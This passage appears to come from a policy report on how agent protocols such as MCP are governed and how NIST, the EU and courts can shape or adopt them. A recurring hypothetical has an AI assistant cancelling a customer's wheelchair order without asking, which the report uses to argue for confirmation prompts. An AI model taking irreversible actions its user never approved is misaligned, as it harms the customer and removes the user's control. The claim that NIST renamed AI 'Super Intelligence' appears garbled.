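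One of their proposals would require consensus within each group of participants. In their example, civil society makes up 15% of a body's participants, and the other 85% could declare a consensus even if most of that 15% objected. Requiring consensus within each group would prevent this, but it would also let any group, including the companies, block progress. An advertisers' group with that power could have stopped W3C from adopting any strong form of Do Not Track. A better first step for the AAIF might be to give users and civil society a few voting seats and require written answers to their objections.

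### Input, process and output legitimacy

Bucknall and colleagues use three kinds of legitimacy from political science to assess whether people have good reason to accept a body's authority. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people affected have a say. Process legitimacy, which scholars usually call "throughput" legitimacy, depends on whether decisions are transparent and whether someone can hold the decision-makers to account. Output legitimacy depends on whether the results serve people's interests.

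MCP does fairly well on transparency and poorly on accountability. Anyone can propose an idea or read the specification's history, but contributors can't remove the decision-makers. Input is also limited, because people whose agents use MCP have no representative unless they join the technical work themselves. Bucknall and colleagues do not assess MCP's output, and the evidence on it is mixed. The maintainers replaced a registration method that had proved insecure, but left the disputed launch of local servers largely to application developers.

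These forms of legitimacy can conflict. Two lead maintainers could impose a security rule that a larger committee would delay for years, and users might be safer as a result. But a good outcome then depends on the two maintainers' judgement, and companies may resist even a sound rule if they suspect it favours a competitor. A clause like PyTorch's, which lets core maintainers remove a lead maintainer, would make MCP's leaders more accountable without slowing ordinary decisions. Under MCP's current rules, only the lead maintainers can propose such a clause.

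## How public bodies can influence a protocol while it is being written

No government has a vote on what MCP requires, but public bodies can influence a protocol before its maintainers publish it. They can fund research, bring companies together, send engineers to working groups, publish tests and example systems, or announce what they will buy. Acting early is easier. Suppose an agency wants MCP to require a confirmation prompt before irreversible actions, such as cancelling an order. While the text is a draft, this means changing a SHOULD to a MUST. A year after publication, the same edit would make many existing applications non-compliant, and their developers would have a reason to oppose it.

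### What each method can change

| Method | What it can change | How late it still works |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Which designs and free code exist | Mostly before companies choose a protocol, though it can pay for repairs later |
| Convening | Shared requirements and vocabulary | Until companies have committed to incompatible products |
| Joining a working group | The exact text | Until the maintainers freeze a revision, then again for the next one |
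| Tests and reference designs | How developers interpret the text | After publication, while products are still new |
| Purchasing | Which optional features suppliers build | Even after wide adoption, if suppliers want the contract |

Joining a working group gives the most precise influence, but an agency has to pay someone to take part for years. It can also fund outside specialists, as the EU has done through StandICT.eu, which gives grants to Europeans who work on international standards. Even then, a good standard may go unused. An engineer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) co-edited BGPsec, a 2017 IETF standard that extends RPKI's protection to the whole path of internet traffic, but almost no networks use it.

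Contributing tests takes less effort. Standards-track changes to MCP need a matching test scenario, so an agency that submits a finished test with its proposal removes one obstacle. A reference design, which is a working example of how to combine several standards, can't change a specification's wording, but buyers can ask suppliers to match it.

Purchasing remains effective later than other methods because a supplier will often add a feature to win a large contract. The US government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology. However, a supplier can build a special version for the government and leave its other customers with the old one.

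### How the US government backed both OSI and TCP/IP

The US government helped fund the internet's protocols, TCP/IP, so their victory over OSI, the official rival, was not simply a victory of industry over government. The US defence research agency funded the design of TCP/IP in the 1970s and later paid for work on a version of the Unix operating system that included it. Universities could get this software cheaply from 1983. The National Science Foundation then chose TCP/IP for the network it built to connect them.

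Other parts of the government supported OSI. NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, began running workshops for OSI developers in 1983. In 1985 a National Research Council committee recommended that the Defense Department move towards OSI. NIST published a purchasing profile in 1988, and from August 1990 federal agencies generally had to specify OSI when they bought new network products that the profile covered. Agencies could comply by buying OSI software while continuing to use TCP/IP. NIST dropped the requirement in 1995.

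OSI therefore benefited from convening, a reference profile and purchasing power, while TCP/IP benefited from early research money and free working code. OSI's complexity and the ARPANET's compulsory switch to TCP/IP also mattered. But the case suggests that purchasing, even by a very large customer, is a poor way to rescue a protocol that users find worse than the alternative.

### The AES competition

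NIST had more success with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a method of scrambling data with a secret key. By the late 1990s the government's existing standard, DES, had become too weak. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine that found a DES key in less than three days.

NIST announced the search for a replacement in January 1997 and invited designs from anywhere in the world. Designers had to publish their methods and agree to let everyone use their design free of charge if it won. Cryptographers spent the next two years trying to break the fifteen entries and comparing their speed. NIST held three public conferences and narrowed the field to five. At the last conference, 86 participants favoured a Belgian design called Rijndael, and 59 favoured the runner-up. NIST chose Rijndael in October 2000, explained its reasons in a long report, and published the final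 standard in November 2001.

Industry adopted AES widely, including in Wi-Fi equipment and processors. Federal demand helped, but companies also needed a replacement for DES and could see that the strongest critics had failed to break AES. NIST had started the selection process before the market settled on another replacement, and it had the authority to pick a winner.

A similar competition could work for parts of an agent protocol that experts can attack and measure, such as a tamper-evident log. Consent screens are harder to compare, but an agency could show each proposed screen to 1,000 people, with the wrong shoe size in the order, and count how many notice. But AES took nearly five years, much longer than MCP took to become a de facto standard.

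### Dual_EC_DRBG: a compromised public standard

Encryption needs random numbers that an attacker can't predict. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways to generate them. One of these, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency.

The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. If *s* is its current secret state, it outputs most of the *x*-coordinate of the point *sQ*, and the *x*-coordinate of *sP* becomes its next state. The two points look unrelated. But whoever chose them could have kept a secret number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*, and could then predict the generator's output:

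1. The attacker sees one output, which lacks 16 bits of the *x*-coordinate, and tries all 65,536 possibilities to find candidates for *sQ*.
2. The attacker multiplies each candidate by *d*. For the right one, *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.
3. The *x*-coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next state. The attacker uses it to compute the next output, checks this against the real one, and can then predict everything that follows.

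Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007, but NIST kept the generator in its standard. In September 2013, the press reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. NIST then advised against using it and removed it in 2015. Nobody has published *d*, so the public evidence for a back door comes from the mathematics and the leaked documents.

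Government certification made the problem worse. The standard let developers generate their own points, but a product that used the generator could be certified only with the published ones. The security company RSA had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in a widely used software library. Reuters reported that RSA had a $10 million contract with the NSA to do so, and RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

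NIST ran the AES and Dual_EC_DRBG processes and invited public comment on both. For AES, outsiders could examine every part of the design, and NIST had to explain its choice. For Dual_EC_DRBG, NIST accepted elliptic-curve points whose origin the NSA had not adequately explained. Outside reviewers advised NIST in 2014 to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. Public bodies that contribute to agent protocols likewise need to explain their own proposals and scrutinize those of others. If an intelligence agency proposed a default identity registry, for example, other participants would need to know who could read its records and why the protocol needed it.

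### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It has three parts:

- **Standards.** NIST supports industry-led standards for agents and US leadership in international standards bodies.
- **Open protocols.** It encourages communities of developers to build and maintain open-source protocols.
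- **Research.** It studies the security and identity of agents.

The initiative leaves the writing of protocols mainly to industry. CAISI had already issued a request for information in January on threats to agents, human oversight, secure development and the monitoring of agents. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm that helps clients respond, notes that CAISI also planned listening sessions with the finance, health and education sectors. The firm adds that NIST's guidance, though voluntary, often influences what regulators expect and what government buyers require.

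One reply to the request, from a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), focused on the gap between what users and agents expect of identity systems and what organisations have implemented. A better protocol would not close this gap by itself. If a shop's login system can only grant access to a whole account, an agent that asks for permission to cancel one order will get either too much access or none.

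NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products, works on identity separately. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project and invited comments from 5 February to 2 April. Its questions, which match many of the gaps in current protocols, include how to connect an agent's identity to a person's, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how to keep tamper-proof records of its actions and intent. The paper also proposed tracking where an agent's instructions and data came from, which would help investigate, for example, why an assistant cancelled a customer's wheelchair order.

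But the wheelchair order falls outside the project. Booth and colleagues limit the first phase to agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation can control both the agent and the systems it uses. They leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, and a shop would put most customers' assistants in that category. This makes the project more manageable but postpones the cases where consumers have the least control.

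The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Kotz explains that two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, told NIST that agent systems need durable logs that separate what a person intended from what an agent did. Separating the two is harder if an agent rarely asks for approval, because there is less evidence of what its user intended. Some responses came from companies with a commercial interest in the answer, such as SpruceID, which sells digital identity software and describes the paper's questions as central to what it builds.

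### What NIST asks of industry protocols

The project plans to build on six existing standards:

| Standard | Who maintains it | What NIST would use it for |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | AAIF | Connecting agents to tools and data |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | IETF | Granting and limiting access |
| OpenID Connect | OpenID Foundation | Logging in and passing on identity information |
| SPIFFE | Cloud Native Computing Foundation | Identifying running programs |
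| SCIM | IETF | Creating, updating and removing agents' identities across systems |
| Next Generation Access Control | A US standards committee, building on NIST research | Deciding access from detailed policies |

NIST helps the maintainers of the standards it chooses, because companies that follow its guidance will ask suppliers to support those standards. Its list omits A2A and the payment protocols, although the paper invited suggestions for other standards.

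In *Back to the Future*, an August blog post that draws on the comments, NIST said it wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. It also wants tokens to be short-lived, narrow in scope and valid for only one service, and it wants people to stop giving agents their passwords.

The post also mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth that can describe a permission in more detail than a scope can. A customer could use it to let an assistant cancel one particular order instead of any order. NIST presents the extension as an available improvement but does not ask MCP's maintainers to require it.

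NIST warns about approval fatigue and points out that elicitation, the MCP feature for asking users questions during a task, could be used to obtain their passwords. MCP already warns against using elicitation for sensitive information. The post acknowledges that standards for human approval may not exist yet, and describes companies' emerging practices instead of proposing a rule.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October with principles for the systems that manage agents' identities. The term "Agent Identity Management System" had already appeared in the IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a July draft that explains how to apply SPIFFE, OAuth and related standards to agents. The shared term does not prove that one document influenced the other, but NIST may be taking ideas from industry as well as supplying them.

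There is no clear evidence so far that NIST's work has changed a specification. The August post reviews many standards but names none that changed because of the project. MCP's July revision improved how applications register, but Carleton and Parecki had proposed that method a year earlier, before the initiative existed. A proposal that cited NIST's guidance and made an optional safeguard mandatory would be better evidence. Booth and colleagues list feedback to standards bodies among the project's aims, so such a proposal could still appear.

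### Federal purchasing

NIST's advice would have more effect if agencies put it into their contracts. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to support AI evaluation during procurement for USAi, according to a NIST notice. USAi is a platform that gives agencies access to AI tools. Evaluators could in principle use the same process to test whether an agent uses short-lived tokens or keeps adequate logs.

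First the government would have to decide what it wants. Doug Cossa, a senior US intelligence official, said in August that agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). If every agency asks for a different design, suppliers will build several and the government will lose much of the influence it would have as a single large customer. But choosing one design too early could repeat the mistake with OSI. Agencies could reduce that risk by requiring results, such as the ability to revoke an agent's access within a minute, and letting suppliers choose the protocol.

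### Public members of the AAIF

Some public bodies have joined the consortium directly. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) lists the US Army, the government of New South Wales, and the US national laboratories Sandia and Pacific Northwest among the associates that had joined by May. NIST has since joined.

Associates have no vote, but their engineers can submit proposals, and MCP's maintainers would have good reason to listen to a large potential customer. However, most of the public bodies that are associates do research or defence work. The US Army and shoppers both benefit from secure tokens, but the Army has no particular reason to argue for clearer consent screens in shops. A consumer-protection agency that wanted clearer screens would have to send its own people or support a group such as Consumer Reports, which joined at the same time.

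### Europe, the ITU and China

The EU is creating demand through law. By the end of 2026, each member state must offer its residents a digital identity wallet, an application that stores official credentials and lets its owner prove facts or sign documents. Banks and some other businesses will have to accept it from late 2027. The EU built the wallet's technical framework partly on OpenID Foundation specifications that were still drafts, and paid for large pilots to test them. The specifications therefore had a committed public customer before they were finished.

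McConvey (2026) reports in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* that WE BUILD, a European pilot for business uses of the wallet, and the FIDO Alliance see the wallet as a basis for trust in agent transactions. It could fill a gap in AP2, where the company behind an agent may sign a payment mandate for the user. With a wallet, users could sign their own mandates with a type of electronic signature that has the same legal effect in the EU as a handwritten one. This would be much better evidence that a particular person approved the purchase, though it wouldn't show that the person had noticed an error in the order, such as the wrong shoe size. Protocol writers would also have to agree on how an agent presents the signature.

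Governments have more direct control at the ITU, a United Nations agency in which states are members. The ITU has begun to publish recommendations on AI agents, but companies don't have to follow them. Its formal status also doesn't guarantee support for proposals made there. In 2019 Huawei and Chinese partners proposed a new set of internet protocols called "New IP". Western governments and internet engineers objected that it would duplicate existing work and could give states more control over users, and the proposal stalled.

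China's government supervises the committees that write its national standards, including those working on how agents connect to each other. Most national standards are recommendations, but the government can make some mandatory and so require domestic adoption, a power NIST lacks. Chinese companies also take part in industry-led work. Alibaba, for example, belongs to the AAIF. If China required a protocol incompatible with MCP, foreign companies that wanted to serve Chinese users' agents would have to support both.

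### Staff, speed and national interests

A small group writes NIST's documents on agent identity. The concept paper has four authors. Three of them wrote the October post with one new colleague, and two of those three wrote the August post. One of them, Bill Fisher, also leads NCCoE programmes on public safety and data security. Other staff may work on the project without signing its papers, but more than 600 responses are a lot for a small team to read. By contrast, the AAIF's largest members can assign engineers to a single protocol full-time.

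The project has also moved more slowly than MCP. NIST stopped taking comments on the concept paper on 2 April, seven weeks before MCP's maintainers froze their July revision. That revision was a month old when the August post came out. In November the NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the agency now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of AI) still listed the project as soliciting comments, with a draft project description to come. The NCCoE had by then published a summary of the responses and begun to accept feedback continuously. A practice guide based on laboratory work will take longer, and MCP's maintainers now plan two releases a year. NIST could have more influence if it submitted individual proposals and tests as it finished them and left the complete guide for later.

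Other countries may be less willing to follow NIST because it also promotes US interests. The focus areas NIST (2026) lists for CAISI include encouraging the adoption of US AI abroad, tracking competition with China and protecting US AI from adversaries. NIST's wider AI Consortium will promote US-developed AI as well as work on measurement, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). These aims can coincide with the interests of foreign users, who also want agents that are hard to hijack. But they could conflict over where an agent's logs are stored or which government's credentials a shop has to accept. NIST made its encryption standard, AES, easier for other countries to trust by choosing a Belgian design over three American finalists.

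## How public bodies take over a finished standard

NIST can help shape a protocol, but it can't make a shop follow one. Legislatures, regulators and courts can make shops follow a protocol without writing technical rules themselves. They can name a finished standard in a law, recognise the organisation that wrote it, presume that products meeting it comply with the law, or use it to judge whether a company was careless.

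### Incorporation by reference

A law can make a standard binding by naming it instead of copying its text, which is called incorporation by reference. For example, a rule could require every shop that accepts requests from agents to follow MCP's authorization specification of 28 July 2026. Each MUST for servers would then become a legal duty. Each SHOULD would remain a recommendation, so an agency that wanted shops to tell agents which scopes they needed would have to add that requirement itself.

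In the United States, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 generally requires federal agencies to use standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies" instead of writing their own. An agency can refuse if a standard conflicts with the law or is impractical, but it must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under Circular A-119, OMB's guidance to agencies on applying this policy, such a body should be open, represent a balance of interests, follow due process, have an appeals process and decide by consensus.

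MCP would probably not qualify, because its two lead maintainers can veto any decision and nobody outside the project hears appeals. The circular still allows agencies to use specifications from other private groups, including consortia, but the act would favour a suitable alternative if a qualifying body published one.

### Fixed and automatic references

When a US federal regulation incorporates a standard, it adopts only the edition it names. To adopt a later edition, the agency normally has to propose a new rule and consider comments. Circular A-119 suggests reviewing incorporated standards every three to five years. MCP's maintainers plan to publish six to ten revisions in that time.

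An outdated reference can make users less safe. Suppose a regulator had adopted MCP's March 2025 revision, which recommended Dynamic Client Registration. MCP's maintainers deprecated this insecure registration method in July 2026, but the regulation would have kept recommending it until it was amended.

A law can avoid this by referring to whatever version is current, as Nevada's does for PCI DSS, but doing so gives lawmaking power to a private body. In 1936, in *Carter v. Carter Coal*, the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry. In 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, it upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company helped calculate the charges, because a federal agency made the final decisions. A federal law that automatically adopted every MCP revision without agency review would therefore be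 legally risky.

A 2018 Ohio law gives a business a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if its security programme reasonably follows a listed framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. When a framework changes, the business has a year to adapt. This compromise keeps the law up to date, but because the defence is optional, the body that writes a framework gains less power than it would under a mandate.

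### Recognition of a private body

A government can also give an organisation a continuing role in writing rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and its predecessor spent decades writing voluntary standards for the power grid. After a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people, Congress authorised the federal energy regulator, FERC, to certify one organisation to write binding standards. FERC chose NERC in 2006.

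A NERC standard becomes binding in the United States only when FERC approves it. FERC can't rewrite the text, but it can send a standard back or order NERC to address a particular problem. In 2007 it approved 83 of the first 107 standards and told NERC to improve 56 of those 83.

This arrangement deals with both problems with references. NERC can propose an update whenever the grid changes, and FERC can refuse it. Regulators can also attach governance conditions to recognition, as the CFPB did when it required balanced decision-making for open banking. A regulator could offer to recognise the AAIF if the AAIF gave shops and consumer groups a vote and made MCP's lead maintainers removable. But MCP is already widely used without recognition, so the AAIF might decide the offer wasn't worth the loss of control.

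### Evidence of reasonable care

A standard can also affect a lawsuit even when no law mentions it. In negligence cases, courts ask whether the defendant took reasonable care, and an industry's usual practice is evidence of what is reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held that following the usual practice does not by itself prove reasonable care.

In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the T.J. Hooper, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They had no working radios, so they missed storm warnings that would have led a careful captain to seek shelter, and two barges sank. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand nevertheless held the tugs' owner responsible, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment. Hand wrote that courts must ultimately decide what care the law requires.

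Suppose an assistant cancels a customer's wheelchair order without asking, and the customer sues the company behind it. The company could point out that MCP only recommends confirmation prompts and that competitors leave them out too. This would help its defence, but the court could still find that a prompt before an irreversible action is so easy to add that leaving it out was careless. If the company had ignored a requirement that MCP marks as a "MUST", the customer would have strong evidence against it.

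Courts act only after someone has suffered harm and brought a case. US law also often bars negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the customer has to rely on a contract that the company probably wrote. Negligence claims are therefore most useful when an agent's mistake injures someone or damages property.

### Presumption of conformity in the EU

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set general "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The European Commission explained the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

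1. The Commission requests a standard from one or more of the three recognised European organisations: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.
2. The organisation drafts it. Commission officials can attend meetings and comment, but they don't vote or write the text.
3. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and its original request.
4. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

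A product that meets the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat it as complying with the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence that it doesn't. A company may ignore the standard and demonstrate compliance another way, but this is usually slower and less certain.

The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an established international standard for managing AI, as a way to meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, partly because the two define risk differently. MCP would face a similar obstacle if a European body adopted it, because most of its strict rules protect accounts from unauthorised access and do little to ensure that a user understood a request.

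### The AI Act's late standards

The EU postponed its AI Act duties for high-risk systems partly because the standards weren't ready. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose AI models and instead refers companies to a code of practice, which doesn't provide a presumption of conformity.

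For people who apply for jobs through AI screening systems, the amendment delays the act's protections by 16 months, to December 2027. The EU could have protected them sooner by keeping the original date, since companies can comply without harmonised standards. But small companies would then have found it expensive to work out what general terms such as "appropriate" accuracy required. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to the delay on different grounds, arguing that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement merely bought time.

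In February 2025, well before the second deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. According to the European Commission, they found faults in the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how the standards fitted together.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public couldn't find out whom the experts worked for. The Commission replied that, in a survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the participants. This is weak evidence of balance, because an "independent" expert may have industry clients and a count of people doesn't show who wrote the text. Outsiders can't check for such ties, since the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed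 each expert. The ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, supported the complaint at least on the need for more transparency.

### Whether standard-setting hands policy to industry

The delay may give companies even more influence than a committee would. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that when a law requires an AI system to be accurate or fair and no standard defines those terms, the company that makes the system has to define them. If someone later sues, the company's own documents may be the most detailed account of compliance that the court has.

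Suppose a government agency uses AI to look for fraudulent benefit claims, and no standard sets an acceptable rate of false accusations. If the vendor accepts 5%, the system will wrongly flag 5,000 of every 100,000 honest claimants. Just Security cites the Dutch tax authority, which wrongly accused about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud after using a risk-scoring algorithm. A published limit might have exposed the problem earlier, but only if someone had measured the error rate and enforced the limit.

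The article proposes a useful test, which is whether a regulator can judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. MCP passes this test with its rule that servers must reject tokens meant for other servers, but not with its principle that users must understand what they consent to.

The usual reply is that regulators lack the knowledge to write these rules. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that the people with the deepest technical expertise often have different interests from the public, but point out that those best placed to represent society's values often can't write a workable specification. Detailed government rules also go out of date quickly. The European Commission similarly defends industry's central role, arguing that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical expertise.

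But expertise doesn't settle every question in a standard. The acceptable rate of false accusations, for example, depends on how much harm they do and how much fraud the public will tolerate. A legislature could set the limit and leave engineers to specify how to measure it. The Commission concluded from its 2025 review that it had enough expertise to assess the drafts, so a regulator that can't write a standard may still recognise a bad one. Just Security recommends that lawyers and technical experts draft legal provisions together from the start. This would give standards bodies clearer instructions, though it wouldn't remove companies' interest in keeping the standards vague.

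### Testing MCP against the EU's criteria

The EU has a separate route for specifications from consortia. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, notes that the regulation provides a legal basis for identifying technical specifications for information and communications technology. After consulting governments and industry, the Commission can approve a specification, which public buyers may then name in their tenders. The Commission approved IPv6 and DNSSEC in 2014. Approval doesn't oblige private companies to use a specification, and it doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

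MCP's authorization specification would meet some of the main criteria in the regulation's Annex II:

| Criterion | Evidence for MCP | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Openness: all interested parties can take part in decisions | Anyone can propose a change, but only maintainers decide | Unclear |
| Consensus: general agreement, without favouring any stakeholder | Core maintainers vote, and either lead maintainer can veto the result | Unmet |
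| Transparency: public records and answers to comments, with an effort to achieve balance | Proposals and the text's history are public, but users and shops have no reserved role | Records met, balance unclear |
| Licensing: essential patents available on fair and reasonable terms | Contributors license their patents free of charge, but other companies' patents aren't covered | Met for contributors, otherwise unclear |
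| Maintenance: guaranteed support over a long period | A foundation hosts the project, and deprecated features last at least 12 months | Unclear |
| Market acceptance: compliant products from different vendors | Several large platforms support MCP, and thousands of servers use OAuth | Probably met |

Consensus is the requirement MCP most clearly fails. The regulation requires the absence of sustained opposition from any important group affected, though not unanimity, and MCP's rules let its maintainers adopt a change despite such opposition. The maintainers could fix this without giving every shop a vote, for example by publishing unresolved objections and allowing an appeal to people who don't work for the AAIF's platinum members.

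Many MCP servers that use OAuth have security flaws, so market acceptance depends on what the Commission counts as compliant. The regulation calls for working examples rather than universal compliance, so a few well-built products from different vendors could be enough.

MCP's authorization rules could cause trouble in two further ways. The regulation requires a nonprofit membership organisation to have developed the specification, but these rules began at Anthropic before the AAIF took over. They also rely on OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft, so a public buyer would have to specify which draft it meant.

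### The October 2026 proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement for Regulation 1025/2012. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. At two releases a year, MCP's maintainers would still publish eight revisions in four years. More important for agent protocols, the proposal would let the Commission make wider use of outside specifications under defined conditions. The Commission could also ask organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI to contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised.

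According to ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article from a Greek open-technology organisation, standards bodies would have to publish a list of everyone who took part in developing each standard. This would address part of the complaint about the AI committee. The article also warns that "common specifications", a fallback for when no harmonised standard is available, could become a parallel standards system if the Commission used them too freely.

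Groups that represent users and small firms support parts of the plan. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, argues in CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness and that the Commission should keep the final say on whether a standard complies with the law. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) welcomes the aims but calls for stronger representation of small firms. The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal and can change it.

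### Access to the binding text

Many standards bodies hold copyright in their standards and sell copies. If a law makes such a standard binding, people may have to pay to read the rules they must follow. Public.Resource.Org, a US nonprofit that puts legal texts online, has challenged this in the United States and Europe.

In the United States, three standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org for posting standards that governments had incorporated into law. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled that free, noncommercial posting of incorporated standards was fair use, a limited exception to copyright. The court did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law.

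Public.Resource.Org and the Irish group Right to Know asked the European Commission for access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest in reading the law outweighed those interests. It relied on its 2016 *James Elliott Construction* ruling that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

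The European Commission interprets the 2024 ruling as giving no right to see drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because a draft has no legal effect until the Commission publishes the reference. People can therefore read the final rule but may not be able to find out who argued for it. They can comment on drafts during a public enquiry, but by then the committee has made many of its choices. The October proposal would make free access to the finished standards a legal requirement, with dedicated online repositories.

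Copyright is a smaller problem for MCP, since anyone can read the specification for free. But free standards also need funding, and the AAIF gets much of its money from members whose fees buy board seats. If standards bodies replaced their sales income with such fees, more people could read the standards, but large companies might gain more control over them. Public funding would avoid this. The Commission already gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on all kinds of standards.

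### Removing a rule

Rules can persist long after the reasons for them have gone, because by the time expert advice changes, companies have built the old rule into their software, contracts and audits. For years, many organisations made people change their passwords every few months, partly on NIST's advice. In 2017 NIST advised against routine changes, because people tend to respond by choosing weaker, more predictable passwords. Changing passwords every 90 days is still one way under PCI DSS to protect some accounts that rely on a password alone.

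Agent protocols would have the same problem. If a law required one prompt per tool call and researchers later found that people approved every prompt without reading it, each company would have to redesign its consent screens. Some might resist a better rule because they had just paid to implement the old one. A legislature could limit the cost by requiring a result, such as a way for customers to stop an irreversible action, and naming an MCP revision as one accepted way to achieve it. It could also make the reference to that revision expire after two years unless a regulator renewed it.
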